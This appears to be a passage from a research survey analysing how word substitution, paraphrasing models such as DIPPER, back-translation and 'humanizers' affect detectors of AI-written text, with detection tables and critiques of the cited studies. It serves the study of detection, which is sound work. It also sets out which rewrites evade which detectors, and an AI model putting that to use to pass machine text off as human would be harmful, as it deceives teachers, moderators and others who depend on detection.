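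Far more of the rewrites still count as successes under a looser rule, which requires only that the text keep its true label. Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues relabelled only 28% of successful rewrites, and not always because of the attack. The hate-speech results are similar. Most altered posts were still hateful, and success rates on the fresh sample were 77% to 93% even when the attack couldn't change identity words. Under the looser rule, perhaps a sixth to a quarter of the reported successes were false.

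The two estimates differ so much because a clumsy or ungrammatical sentence can still be clearly negative or hateful. A spammer or an abusive poster could use most of TextFooler's rewrites, but someone who needs polished prose, such as a student submitting an essay, could use few of them.

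## Free rewriting by a language model without feedback

A synonym attack edits the original text, while a language model that paraphrases it writes a new one. Without feedback from the classifier, the model evades detection only if the changes it would make anyway happen to alter the classifier's decision.

### How a language model paraphrases

The model takes the whole original text, x, as input and writes the new text, x′, one token at a time. It gives a complete rewrite of n tokens the probability

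P(x′ | x) = P(x′₁ | x) × P(x′₂ | x, x′₁) × … × P(x′ₙ | x, x′₁, …, x′ₙ₋₁).

Each token in the rewrite depends on the original and on the new tokens before it, so one early choice can change the rest of the text. For example, an invented news item might read, "Inspectors found cracks in the bridge, and it closed in March. Repairs will cost £4 million. The council hopes to reopen it by autumn." A paraphrasing model might turn it into "Structural cracks forced the bridge to close in March. A £4 million repair programme is now under way, and the bridge will reopen by autumn."

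After the model opened with "Structural cracks", the inspectors were hard to fit into the sentence, so it left them out. It also reduced three sentences to two, changing word choice, order, sentence boundaries and length in the same rewrite.

The language model added "structural" and "is now under way", which nothing in the original suggested. A model tends to pick wording that was common in similar contexts in its training data, so these phrases come from the model and would probably appear whoever had written the original. A paraphrase therefore removes some of the original author's cues and adds some of the model's.

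### DIPPER and its two controls

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built DIPPER, a language model with 11 billion parameters, so that they could adjust how heavily it rewrites text. They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages with the same content in different words, taken from foreign novels with more than one English translation. To make each pair, they matched up the sentences of two translations, took a run of sentences from one and the corresponding run from the other, and shuffled the sentences in the second run. They then measured how much the two runs differed and trained DIPPER to produce the first from the shuffled second, given those measurements and the surrounding text.

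The measurements became DIPPER's controls. Lexical diversity, L, reflects how few words the two versions have in common. Order diversity, O, is based on Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of shared words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

If two versions share three words and one of the three word pairs has switched order, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Both controls run from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, and L20 changes roughly a fifth of the words.

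A setting for how much to rewrite, such as DIPPER's, is a target rather than a strict limit like a cap on changed words. DIPPER learned to associate the number with an amount of rewriting, but nothing rejects an output that changes too much or too little. Loosening a cap can't hurt a perfect attacker, because every rewrite allowed before is still allowed. That argument doesn't apply to DIPPER's setting, because raising it makes heavy rewrites more likely and light ones less likely, including any light ones that would have worked. The effect of raising the setting therefore has to be determined by experiment.

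Krishna and colleagues had several language models continue Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens, then put each continuation through DIPPER once. These are the detection rates at 1% false positives for text by GPT-2, a model from 2019:

| DIPPER setting | DetectGPT | OpenAI's classifier | GPTZero | RankGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 70.3% | 21.6% | 13.9% | 13.5% |
| L20 | 28.7% | 19.2% | 9.1% | 15.8% |
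| L40 | 15.4% | 17.8% | 7.3% | 18.0% |
| L60 | 8.7% | 13.3% | 7.1% | 19.8% |
| L60, O60 | 4.6% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 28.5% |

The paper became well known for the drop in DetectGPT's detection rate. Nearly two-thirds of that drop came at the lightest setting, and each further step lowered the rate by less. The detection rate of OpenAI's classifier, a trained detector, was already low and fell by about a third, then recovered slightly when DIPPER also changed the order of the text. DIPPER barely affected this classifier on answers to questions generated with the newer GPT-3.5. It caught 40.5% of them before paraphrasing, 43.1% at both L20 and L40, and 38.1% at the heaviest setting. RankGen, a model that judges how well a passage continues a prompt, caught more text at every step. Krishna and colleagues think this is because the paraphrases were poorer continuations than the originals.

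These results are now mostly out of date. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate, and DetectGPT was already failing on stronger generators. At a 1% false positive rate, DetectGPT caught none of GPT-3.5's continuations even before paraphrasing, so Krishna and colleagues had to report that comparison at a 20% rate. Later tests of a single DIPPER pass gave quite different results. When Shill and Nandi tested one pass against nine detectors in 2026, all nine caught fewer texts at a 1% false positive rate, but Binoculars' detection rate fell only slightly and AUROC rose for five detectors.

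### Asking for the same meaning and checking for it

The paraphrase of the bridge story contains two errors. In the original, the council only hoped to reopen the bridge by autumn, and there was no mention of repairs having begun. A model could produce this paraphrase even when told to keep the meaning exactly.

*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025), a benchmark for testing detectors on paraphrased text, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o received the same human-written sentences with two different instructions. One asked for a paraphrase, and the other asked for an equivalent sentence with as little rewording as possible. The average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between embeddings of the old and new sentences was 0.068 for the paraphrases and 0.195 for the sentences that were supposed to stay closer to the original. This result is surprising enough that someone should repeat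 the experiment, but it is a good reason not to treat the wording of a prompt as evidence about the output.

Krishna and colleagues checked whether their paraphrases kept the original meaning using P-SP, a similarity score that averages 0.76 for pairs of human translations of the same paragraph and 0.09 for random paragraphs from the same book. They counted the meaning as roughly preserved if a paraphrase scored above 0.76. For GPT-2's continuations, 99.2% of paraphrases passed at L20 and 94.3% at the heaviest setting. For GPT-3.5's, the share fell from 97.6% to 88.4%. Heavier rewriting therefore lost some meaning, and the loss grew as the additional gain against DetectGPT shrank.

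This check came after the rewriting and rejected nothing, so the paraphrases that failed it are still in the detection figures. That matters little for the headline result. At the heaviest setting, 95.4% of the paraphrased GPT-2 texts got past DetectGPT and 94.3% passed the check, so at least 89.7% must have done both. (About 30% of the originals had already got past DetectGPT without any help.)

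P-SP easily separates a paraphrase from another paragraph of the same novel, but detecting that "hopes to" has become "will" is much harder, so the bridge paraphrase would probably pass this check. Krishna and colleagues also had people compare paraphrases with their originals, and these ratings supported the automatic score. For PADBen, Zha and colleagues rely on weaker evidence. They cite a Jaccard similarity of 0.798 between human texts and human paraphrases as confirmation that the meaning survived. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together, so "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" score 0.8 despite having opposite meanings.

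### Paraphrasing the paraphrase

An attacker who wants a heavier rewrite can feed the output back into the paraphraser. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) calls this recursive paraphrasing and uses it to test a range of detectors. It reports a slight loss of quality, but finds that recursively paraphrasing a question-answering dataset didn't affect performance on that dataset. This is a more practical way to check that meaning is preserved than comparing embeddings, at least for the facts the questions ask about. But Krishna and colleagues warned that repeated passes through DIPPER would change the meaning too much.

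PADBen tracks the drift from pass to pass. Zha and colleagues took 100 human-written texts, mostly single sentences, and had a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, paraphrase each one ten times in a row. They measured how far each version had moved from the original:

| Passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance from the original | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.099 | 0.118 | 0.134 |

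Nearly half of the total movement happened in the first pass, and the last five passes together added only 0.016. The later passes may add little because little of the original phrasing is left to replace. If each pass replaces 60% of what remains, 40% is left after one pass, 16% after two and about 6% after three. The rewriter is then mostly rewording its own output, and it is less likely to change phrases that it already tends to choose. Small errors of meaning can still accumulate, since each pass works only from the previous version. If the first paraphrase of the bridge story drops the word "hopes", a later pass can restore it only by chance.

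Zha and colleagues found that the paraphrased human texts moved away from their originals, but their distance from a set of machine-written texts stayed at about 0.70 through all ten passes. They take this as evidence of an "intermediate laundering region", where the meaning has shifted but the original writer's patterns remain.

The distance of 0.70 probably means only that the texts being compared were about unrelated subjects, such as a company merger and a football match. In PADBen's other experiment, machine-written and machine-paraphrased versions of the same sentences were only 0.214 apart on average. Ten rounds of paraphrasing don't change a text's subject, so the distance would stay flat whatever happened to the style. The embeddings were also designed to represent meaning, so a text can come to sound more like a machine or more like a person without its embedding changing much.

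The evidence that the original patterns survive has a similar problem. It comes from a second set of distances, taken from the paraphrasing model's internal activations. For machine-written text, these grew from 0.011 to 0.018 between the second and tenth passes, counted from the first paraphrase, while the embedding distances grew from 0.047 to 0.091. Zha and colleagues infer that surface patterns changed less than meaning. But the two spaces have different scales, and distances in one may typically be smaller than in the other.

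In their detector tests, RADAR scored an AUROC of 0.910 when telling human sentences from machine-written ones in pairs, and 0.909 when the machine sentences had been paraphrased three times. Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.787 to 0.606 on the same two tasks. Repeated paraphrasing therefore helped against Fast-DetectGPT, which is likelihood-based, but not against RADAR, whose training had included paraphrases. RADAR was still unreliable on single sentences, which give a detector very little evidence. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 14% of the machine sentences in either condition.

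No detector could distinguish text paraphrased once from text paraphrased three times. All of them scored close to 0.5, which is consistent with a paraphraser leaving most of its traces on the first pass.

### The rewriter's signature

A paraphraser's traces are easiest to see in text that a language model didn't write. Shill and Nandi ran human documents through DIPPER. At thresholds that flagged 1% of the original documents, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased ones and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Since the originals had no machine author, DIPPER must have raised the scores. However, RADAR flagged only 3% and two older measures of likelihood flagged almost none, so not every detector picks up these traces.

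When a language model rewrites machine-written text, its own style partly replaces that of the model that wrote the original. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) describes a word-based classifier that identified which of seven language models had written a passage. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 96.7% after translation into another language and back, 53.1% after paraphrasing, and 29.0% after a change of style. Guessing would give about 14%. A second classifier fell from 96.0% to 9.4% after the change of style, which is worse than guessing and might happen if the rewritten passages resembled the output of another model on the list. The evidence that separated the passages from a set of human texts survived the rewriting, so an investigator could still tell that a model had written a passage, but often not which one.

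Different rewriters also seem to share habits. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) trained a simple classifier on pairs of texts about the same problem, one original and one rewritten by a language model, so that it couldn't tell them apart by subject. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.880 on new problems and still worked on rewrites by other models. A rewriting prompt in a different style lowered the score only to 0.865. With formatting quirks left in the training texts, the score was higher, at 0.969, but the classifier did worse on other models' rewrites because it had learned the quirks.

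It is less clear how much of the original generator's style remains after paraphrasing. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) treats each model as an author with a recognisable style. A model's fingerprint is how often its texts use particular short runs of words, characters and parts of speech. A simple classifier trained on these counts separated human from machine text with an F1 score of 0.992. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

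After DIPPER paraphrased the machine texts, F1 fell to 0.761, or to 0.848 for a version of the classifier that used BERT embeddings instead of the counts. A classifier that flagged everything would score 0.667 on a test set with equal numbers of human and machine texts, so paraphrasing had removed much of the fingerprint that the count-based classifier had learned. Later papers cite this work as showing that fingerprints survive paraphrasing, which is true but overstates the result.

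The paraphrased texts may still have had a fingerprint. McGovern and colleagues found that their classifier worked well on new subjects but missed many more texts from a model absent from its training data. DIPPER was also absent from that data, so some of the drop may reflect an unfamiliar fingerprint, which a classifier could learn from examples of DIPPER's output.

### When a bigger change makes text easier to detect

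In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) had three language models write Reddit comments, then rewrote the comments with DIPPER, GPT-4o-mini, and TinyStyler, a small model that imitates the style of sample texts. They measured AUROC for Binoculars and for StyleDetect, which compares a text's style with that of 100 known machine texts. The last two columns are averages that also include Amazon reviews and blog posts.

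| Rewriter | Binoculars | StyleDetect | Character edits | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.98 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain paraphrase | 0.68 | 0.99 | 157 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini, imitating an author | 0.74 | 0.98 | 134 | 0.91 |
| DIPPER | 0.83 | 0.89 | 227 | 0.84 |
| TinyStyler | 0.92 | 0.87 | 213 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o-mini's rewrites reduced detection by Binoculars. TinyStyler made more changes than GPT-4o-mini and lost more of the meaning, but its rewrites were much easier to detect than the original comments. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute this to statistical artefacts that the style transfer introduced. Binoculars measures predictability, so TinyStyler probably wrote more predictable text than the models that wrote the original comments.

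This need not contradict the 2023 DIPPER results, where heavier rewriting reduced detection by DetectGPT, because Krishna and colleagues increased the rewriting settings of a single model, while Rivera Soto and colleagues compared different models. Heavier rewriting by one model removes more of the generator's cues, but changing the model introduces different cues, which can outweigh those removed. The table also uses AUROC, so, as with Shill and Nandi's DIPPER results, Binoculars may not have detected more of TinyStyler's comments at a strict threshold.

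StyleDetect shows almost the reverse pattern. GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases didn't reduce its score, while DIPPER's and TinyStyler's did. StyleDetect had an advantage, because its 100 examples came from the same models that had written the comments. To test how much this advantage mattered, Rivera Soto and colleagues gave the same examples to a detector that compares meaning. It scored only 0.73 on the comments before paraphrasing, so most of StyleDetect's strength came from the stylistic features. None of the four rewriters did well against both StyleDetect and Binoculars. Those that disguised the original style best also produced the text that Binoculars detected most easily.

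One explanation is that "less like a machine" is a poor target. Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that there is no single human style, only the styles of particular people. They built a paraphraser that imitates a given author, but they also trained it against a detector, which makes it guided rewriting. Guidance appears to matter a great deal. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), plain and repeated paraphrasing made text easier for at least one detector to identify, while paraphrasing guided by a detector lowered detection for every detector tested.

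The author-imitating paraphraser evaded every detector that Rivera Soto and colleagues tried, including StyleDetect, when the detector scored one document at a time. When they averaged scores over several documents, the machine text became detectable again. Five documents were enough for blog posts, which differ from the Reddit comments in the paraphraser's training data, but on Reddit itself the paraphraser still evaded detection with up to 50 documents.

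## Which cues each kind of rewriting moves

Shill and Nandi (2026) applied word substitution and free rewriting to the same texts and scored the results with the same detectors. In their main experiment, swapping about a fifth of the words weakened the detector Binoculars far more than paraphrasing the whole text did, even though free rewriting changes much more of a text.

### The same texts, rewritten both ways

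Shill and Nandi took 1,440 human texts and 720 machine texts from RAID, covering eight kinds of writing, such as news, recipes and poetry. The machine texts came from eleven language models. Shill and Nandi scored each original text and eleven altered versions of it. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) designed these alterations in *RAID* for an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and gets one try, so feedback and repeated attempts can't explain differences between the alterations.

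The synonym attack replaces a median of 21% of the words in each text with similar words generated by BERT. DIPPER produces the paraphrased version in one pass. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) gives RAID's DIPPER settings as L60 and O0, which make DIPPER change many words without deliberately reordering the text.

Seven of the nine detectors are likelihood-based. They are Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT run with three different language models, Lastde (which follows how word probabilities rise and fall through a text), and two older measures that average the probability or the rank of each word. RADAR and a RoBERTa model fitted to ChatGPT's output are trained detectors. These are the detection rates at 1% false positives:

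| Detector | Untouched | Synonyms | DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Lastde | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Average log-probability | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Average rank | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| RADAR | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

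Replacing words with synonyms reduced Binoculars' detections by more than half, while paraphrasing with DIPPER reduced them by less than a tenth. The reduction from DIPPER is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 13 percentage points. Only the two older measures caught slightly less after paraphrasing than after synonym replacement, but they caught very little in either case.

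Synonyms changed the trained detectors' AUROC only slightly, by −0.008 for RADAR and −0.028 for RoBERTa, and Shill and Nandi conclude that synonyms barely affect them. At the strict threshold, however, RADAR lost a third of its detections and RoBERTa about a quarter. Any resistance RADAR has is also not much use, because it missed three-quarters of machine texts even before the attack. Binoculars caught more machine texts after the synonym attack than RADAR did before it.

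Shill and Nandi measured how much each attack changed the text by comparing the words at each position in the original and the rewrite. Synonym replacement changed 20.9% of positions and DIPPER changed 96.1%. This method exaggerates the difference between them, because adding or deleting one word shifts every word after it. Deleting only "the", "a" and "an" changed 81.6% of positions. A fairer measure is how many three-character sequences the two versions share, which gave a similarity to the original of 0.69 for synonym replacement and 0.50 for DIPPER. By this measure, DIPPER still changed more of the text, but far less than five times as much.

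They also say the synonyms preserve meaning better than the paraphrases, with average sentence similarities of 0.917 and 0.874 respectively. That is weak evidence, because Chiang and Lee found that such scores stay high even when the replacements are wrong, so the synonym texts may well contain odd or incorrect words.

Dugan and colleagues had earlier found much the same pattern on RAID, with thresholds set at a 5% false positive rate. Binoculars detected 79.6% of unaltered machine texts, 80.3% after paraphrasing with DIPPER and 43.5% after synonym substitution. RADAR's detection rate fell from 70.9% to about 67% under either attack. Both studies used the same benchmark, so their agreement doesn't show that the pattern holds for other texts.

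### How far the scores moved

Detectors score on different scales, so a fall of 0.1 may be large for one and tiny for another. Shill and Nandi therefore divided each change by the gap between untouched human and machine texts on that detector's own scale:

Δₐ(C) = average over x in C of [S(xₐ) − S(x)] / [S̄(M) − S̄(H)].

Here S(x) is the score of a text x, xₐ is the same text after attack a, and C is the class of texts, human or machine. S̄(M) and S̄(H) are the average scores of unaltered machine and human texts. A shift of −1 lowers a class's scores by the full gap between these two averages.

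Replacing words with synonyms moved the average Binoculars score of machine texts about three-quarters of the way to that of untouched human texts. On a scale where untouched human texts average 0 and untouched machine texts average 1, the machine average fell from 1 to 0.26 and the human average from 0 to −0.30. The table adds five other detectors, with AUROC for untouched texts, for altered machine texts against untouched human texts, and for altered texts of both kinds.

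| Detector | Machine shift | Human shift | AUROC, untouched | AUROC, machine altered | AUROC, both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | −0.74 | −0.30 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | −1.01 | −0.68 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Lastde | −0.78 | −0.38 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Average log-probability | −0.93 | −0.77 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| RADAR | −0.09 | +0.01 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
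| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Shill and Nandi's claim that synonyms move the scores of machine text more than twice as far as those of human text holds for Binoculars and Lastde, but the ratio is about 1.5 for Fast-DetectGPT and 1.2 for average log-probability. On average log-probability, synonyms lowered the scores of both classes by similar amounts and left most of the difference between them intact, so AUROC with both classes altered was almost the same as before the attack. The detection rate still fell because the threshold was the one set on the unaltered human texts.

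The shifts make sense because likelihood-based detectors measure how probable each word is in its context. Suppose a machine text of 100 words has an average log-probability of −2.5 per word, and human texts of the same kind average −3.2. An attack replaces 20 words with synonyms that are each 20 times less likely in that position. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the total falls by about 60 and the average falls to about −3.1, close to the human average. The effect is often larger, since an unexpected word can also make the words after it harder to predict.

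A paraphraser could replace 60 of the same 100 words and leave the average at −2.5 if every new word were as predictable as the one it replaced. DIPPER didn't quite do this, since the detection rate for average log-probability fell from 0.21 to 0.06. But Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT compare the probability of the words in a text with what a language model would expect at each point, so they can still score an unusual passage as machine-like if its words are the ones a model would choose there. These detectors probably held up better because DIPPER is itself a language model and chooses words this way.

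Trained detectors probably combine many small cues, including sentence structure, and scattered synonym swaps disturb only some of them. Shill and Nandi suggest that these detectors depend on word choice and style, which a synonym leaves intact. That can't be quite right, because swapping in a synonym changes the word choice.

The effect of a rewrite also depends on the detector's training data. Dugan and colleagues tested a RoBERTa detector trained on the output of GPT-2. Both kinds of rewriting made machine texts easier to detect. It caught 56.7% of them unaltered, 72.9% after paraphrasing and 79.4% after synonym substitution. They suspect that the models used for the rewrites, BERT and the one underlying DIPPER, made the texts more like the detector's training examples because they date from about the same time as GPT-2.

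### Why paraphrasing raised AUROC

DIPPER made machine scores on RAID more uniform, which can raise AUROC even as the detection rate falls. This happened to five of the nine detectors: Binoculars, RoBERTa and all three versions of Fast-DetectGPT. In this invented set of scores, the detector flags any text scoring above 10.

| Texts | Human scores | Machine scores | Machine texts flagged | AUROC |
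|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 11, 12, 13 | 3 of 5 | 0.75 |
| Machine texts paraphrased | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 9, 9, 9, 11, 11 | 2 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Both paraphrased | 7, 8, 9.5, 10.5 | 9, 9, 9, 11, 11 | 2 of 5 | 0.70 |

The two lowest machine scores rose above every human score, which raised AUROC to 1, while one of the high scores fell below the threshold. RAID contains many low-scoring machine texts whose scores DIPPER can raise. Binoculars perfectly separated ChatGPT's most predictable output from human text, but its AUROC was 0.430 for MPT, an older model whose words were picked more randomly in RAID, so it tended to score MPT's texts as less machine-like than human writing. After DIPPER rewrites such texts in its own wording, they probably look more like ordinary machine output.

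In the last row of the table, the human texts are paraphrased too. Their scores rise, one crosses the threshold, and AUROC falls below its starting value. Shill and Nandi found the same with real texts. Binoculars' AUROC was 0.85 on untouched texts, 0.93 with only the machine texts paraphrased, and 0.81 with both paraphrased. For RoBERTa, the figures were 0.72, 0.81 and 0.65. Much of the apparent gain came from comparing texts paraphrased by DIPPER with untouched ones.

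In an extreme example, one of RAID's alterations inserts zero-width characters between letters, so the page looks unchanged. When Shill and Nandi altered only the machine texts, the AUROC of average log-probability rose from 0.752 to 0.996. When they altered the human texts too, the AUROC was 0.576, and the detector flagged 98% of those human texts. Someone who saw only the first result would think the attack had made the detector nearly perfect.

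Putting look-alike characters in only the machine texts raised the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT by 0.230 when it used GPT-2 for scoring and lowered it by 0.304 when it used GPT-Neo. The method and the texts were the same, so "predictability" is a somewhat different cue for each scoring model.

Shill and Nandi tested 162 combinations of detector and attack across two collections of texts. When they altered only the machine texts, AUROC rose in 39 combinations, and 31 of those rises were statistically significant. When they altered both the human and machine texts, AUROC did not rise significantly in any combination.

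Altering both human and machine texts shows whether a rewrite erases the difference between them, and whether a detector will flag people's own writing after they run it through the same tool. The detection rate on altered machine texts measures evasion more directly, because someone disguising a machine text only needs that text to fall below the threshold. By that measure, synonym substitution was the stronger attack on most of these detectors.

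### A second collection of texts

Shill and Nandi repeated the experiment on DetectRL, which contains scientific abstracts, news, stories and reviews, with machine texts by four models from around 2023. It has its own word-level attack and its own DIPPER paraphrases. It also includes back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back and can change words, order and structure much as a paraphrase does. These are the detection rates at 1% false positives for five of the detectors:

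| Detector | Untouched | Word-level attack | DIPPER | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Average log-probability | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| RADAR | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| RoBERTa | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Word substitution again greatly weakened the likelihood-based detectors, but two of RAID's findings did not hold. A single pass of DIPPER lowered the detection rate for only three of the nine detectors and raised it for five. RoBERTa, which RAID's synonym substitution had hardly affected, dropped from 0.84 to 0.69 in AUROC under DetectRL's word-level attack and missed nearly all of the few texts it had caught before. How well trained detectors resist word substitution therefore depends on the detector and on how the attack chooses its words.

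Back-translation shows that free rewriting can change likelihood cues. It cut Binoculars' detection rate to 0.09, a bigger drop than the word-level attack caused. When average log-probability was used to tell back-translated machine texts from untouched human texts, the AUROC was only 0.25, so the machine texts usually looked less machine-like than the human ones. When the human texts were back-translated too, the AUROC was 0.85. Translation had evidently made both kinds of text much less predictable without removing the difference between them.

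Back-translation had the opposite effect on RADAR. Its AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956 when only the machine texts were back-translated. It fell to 0.554 when the human texts were back-translated too, and RADAR flagged 37% of them. RADAR apparently gives high scores to wording typical of machine translation, whoever wrote the original.

Free rewriting also did better in other comparisons. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) tested a different detection method and found that paraphrasing sentences with a small language model lowered its accuracy more sharply than substituting random synonyms from WordNet. It attributes this to paraphrasing disturbing the text more. The test can't establish that, because it measured synonym substitution by the share of words replaced and paraphrasing by the share of sentences rewritten, and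 equal shares of the two aren't equal amounts of change.

Shportko and Verbitsky (2026), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, found that combinations of detectors that included Binoculars performed best, but their performance also dropped the most under paraphrasing. In a summary of their results, Shill and Nandi say that a commercial "humanizer", a tool sold for making machine text pass as human, cut Binoculars' F1 score from 0.750 to 0.553. They argue that paraphrasing still works when the paraphraser is built for evasion. DIPPER was also built for evasion, so a fairer conclusion is probably that the choice of rewriter matters a great deal.

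Choosing words carefully can also make a small number of substitutions more effective. *RAFT* (2024) limited its attack to about 10% of the words and used other language models to help choose them. In most cases, it lowered AUROC more than DIPPER did at L20 and O60. The comparison shows that changing fewer words can move a detector's score further, but it doesn't isolate the effect of substitution, because DIPPER had no such guidance.

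### "Humanizing" text for a trained detector

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested both kinds of rewriting on a RoBERTa detector trained on M4, a collection of human and machine texts from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific abstracts. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2023, rewrite machine texts three times in a row to make them sound more human and vary their sentence structure. The detector still caught 95% of the rewritten texts.

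They explain this by verb diversity, the number of different verbs in a text divided by the total number of verbs. A text that contains "go" three times and "see" once has a verb diversity of 2/4, or 0.5. Human texts averaged 0.572 and machine texts 0.766. Rewriting the machine texts in response to a request for more human writing raised their average to 0.924, further from the human average.

Length may explain part of that rise, because a short text has fewer chances to repeat a verb. The rewritten texts averaged 18.1 verbs, compared with 50.2 in the machine texts and 61.6 in the human ones. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 17 different verbs in a rewrite, most of them used only once, compared with 38 in a machine text and 35 in a human text. A fair comparison would take the same number of verbs from every text.

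Creanga and Dinu also generated 300 new texts with Mistral, asking it to write for a five-year-old, in a neutral style, or at PhD level. Verb diversity was 0.764 for the children's texts, 0.818 for the neutral ones and 0.948 for the PhD ones. The detector caught 98.8% of the children's texts and all of the others. One children's text that evaded it, an explanation of the food chain, repeated the same sentence pattern with different animals. This fits the idea that repetition helps texts evade detection, but a single example could have escaped for other reasons.

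Treating verb diversity as a general sign of machine writing would be unwise, because *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found that many proposed markers of machine text depend strongly on the model and the kind of writing. In Creanga and Dinu's data, the machine texts were more predictable to GPT-2 than the human ones but compressed less well, which suggests less repetition. A rewrite could therefore change how repetitive a text is without making it much less predictable, or the reverse.

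The same rewriting also affected some cues much more than others. Creanga and Dinu tested a second detector that follows the sequence of events in a text, using verbs to represent the events. Three rounds of rewriting replaced most of the verbs, with changes such as "analyze" to "examine", leaving a Jaccard similarity of only 0.131 between the verbs of the old and new texts. RoBERTa's average score, however, fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9491. The event-based detector performed poorly even on untouched text, so these results suggest which cues the rewriting changed but don't support using that detector.

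Rewriting barely helped texts evade detection in Creanga and Dinu's paper. The average score fell slightly, and the share of texts that evaded detection rose from 0% to 5%. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that rewriting made the texts more detectable.

Even that finding depends on a badly calibrated detector, which flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts at its default threshold. A detector that flags most formal prose will flag formal rewrites too. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false positives, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of machine texts. Creanga and Dinu also report a perfect AUROC on scientific abstracts, which would mean that some threshold separated the two classes almost completely. The two results can't both be true of the same texts, so the calibration figures need checking.

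In Creanga and Dinu's word-substitution test, BERT proposed replacements, and a search kept the one that lowered the detector's score the most at each step. In 49 of 50 texts, the search found no replacement that lowered the score enough to be worth making. Creanga and Dinu take this as a sign that the detector's evidence is spread across the text rather than concentrated in a few words.

That is plausible, but the search may have stopped too early. Detectors of this kind usually add up their evidence and convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9999 corresponds to a total of about 9.2. If one swap lowered the total by a full point, the score would drop only to 0.9997, and a search that looks for visible improvement would reject the swap. Nine such swaps would bring the score close to 0.5. The result shows that single swaps had little visible effect, but a longer series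 might still have worked.

One detector and one small, old rewriter can't settle how trained detectors respond to newer language models.

### A classifier with visible weights

With a neural detector, researchers can only infer which cues a rewrite changed. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, used a linear classifier, whose weights can all be inspected. They trained the English version on UK parliamentary statements from 2014 to 2020 and on statements that Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote from summaries of those statements. The classifier's features are single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it labels a text as machine-written if the total score is zero or more.

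Each weight starts at (c₁ − c₀)/(c₁ + c₀), where c₁ and c₀ are the number of times the feature appears in machine and human texts, respectively. A word that appears 90 times in machine texts and 10 times in human texts starts at 0.8. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce errors. The classifier labelled 95.0% of its test paragraphs correctly and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human paragraphs as machine-written.

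Suvanto and colleagues tried to evade it with a single machine-written sentence of 42 words about Britain's role in international discussions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 13.6 |
| "UK" in place of "United Kingdom" | 8.8 |
| Seven replacements, including "UK" | 2.94 |
| Online "humanizer" | 11.2 to 12.8 |
| Rewritten by Gemini to sound more human | about −0.3 |

Replacing "United Kingdom" lowered the score by 4.8, because people writing these statements usually wrote "UK". The other six replacements, such as "allies" for "partners" and "protect" for "uphold", lowered it by 5.9 in total, or about 1 each. Changing a word also changes the pairs it forms with its neighbours, so the effect of a swap can depend on whether the attack has changed those neighbours too.

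Seven synonym replacements left the score above zero, and Suvanto and colleagues conclude that simple synonyms were not enough to evade the classifier in this case. But they chose the words by hand and didn't search for the best combination. Three more swaps of average effect would have brought the score to about zero, and the sentence still contained candidates such as "stability", "prosperity" and "important".

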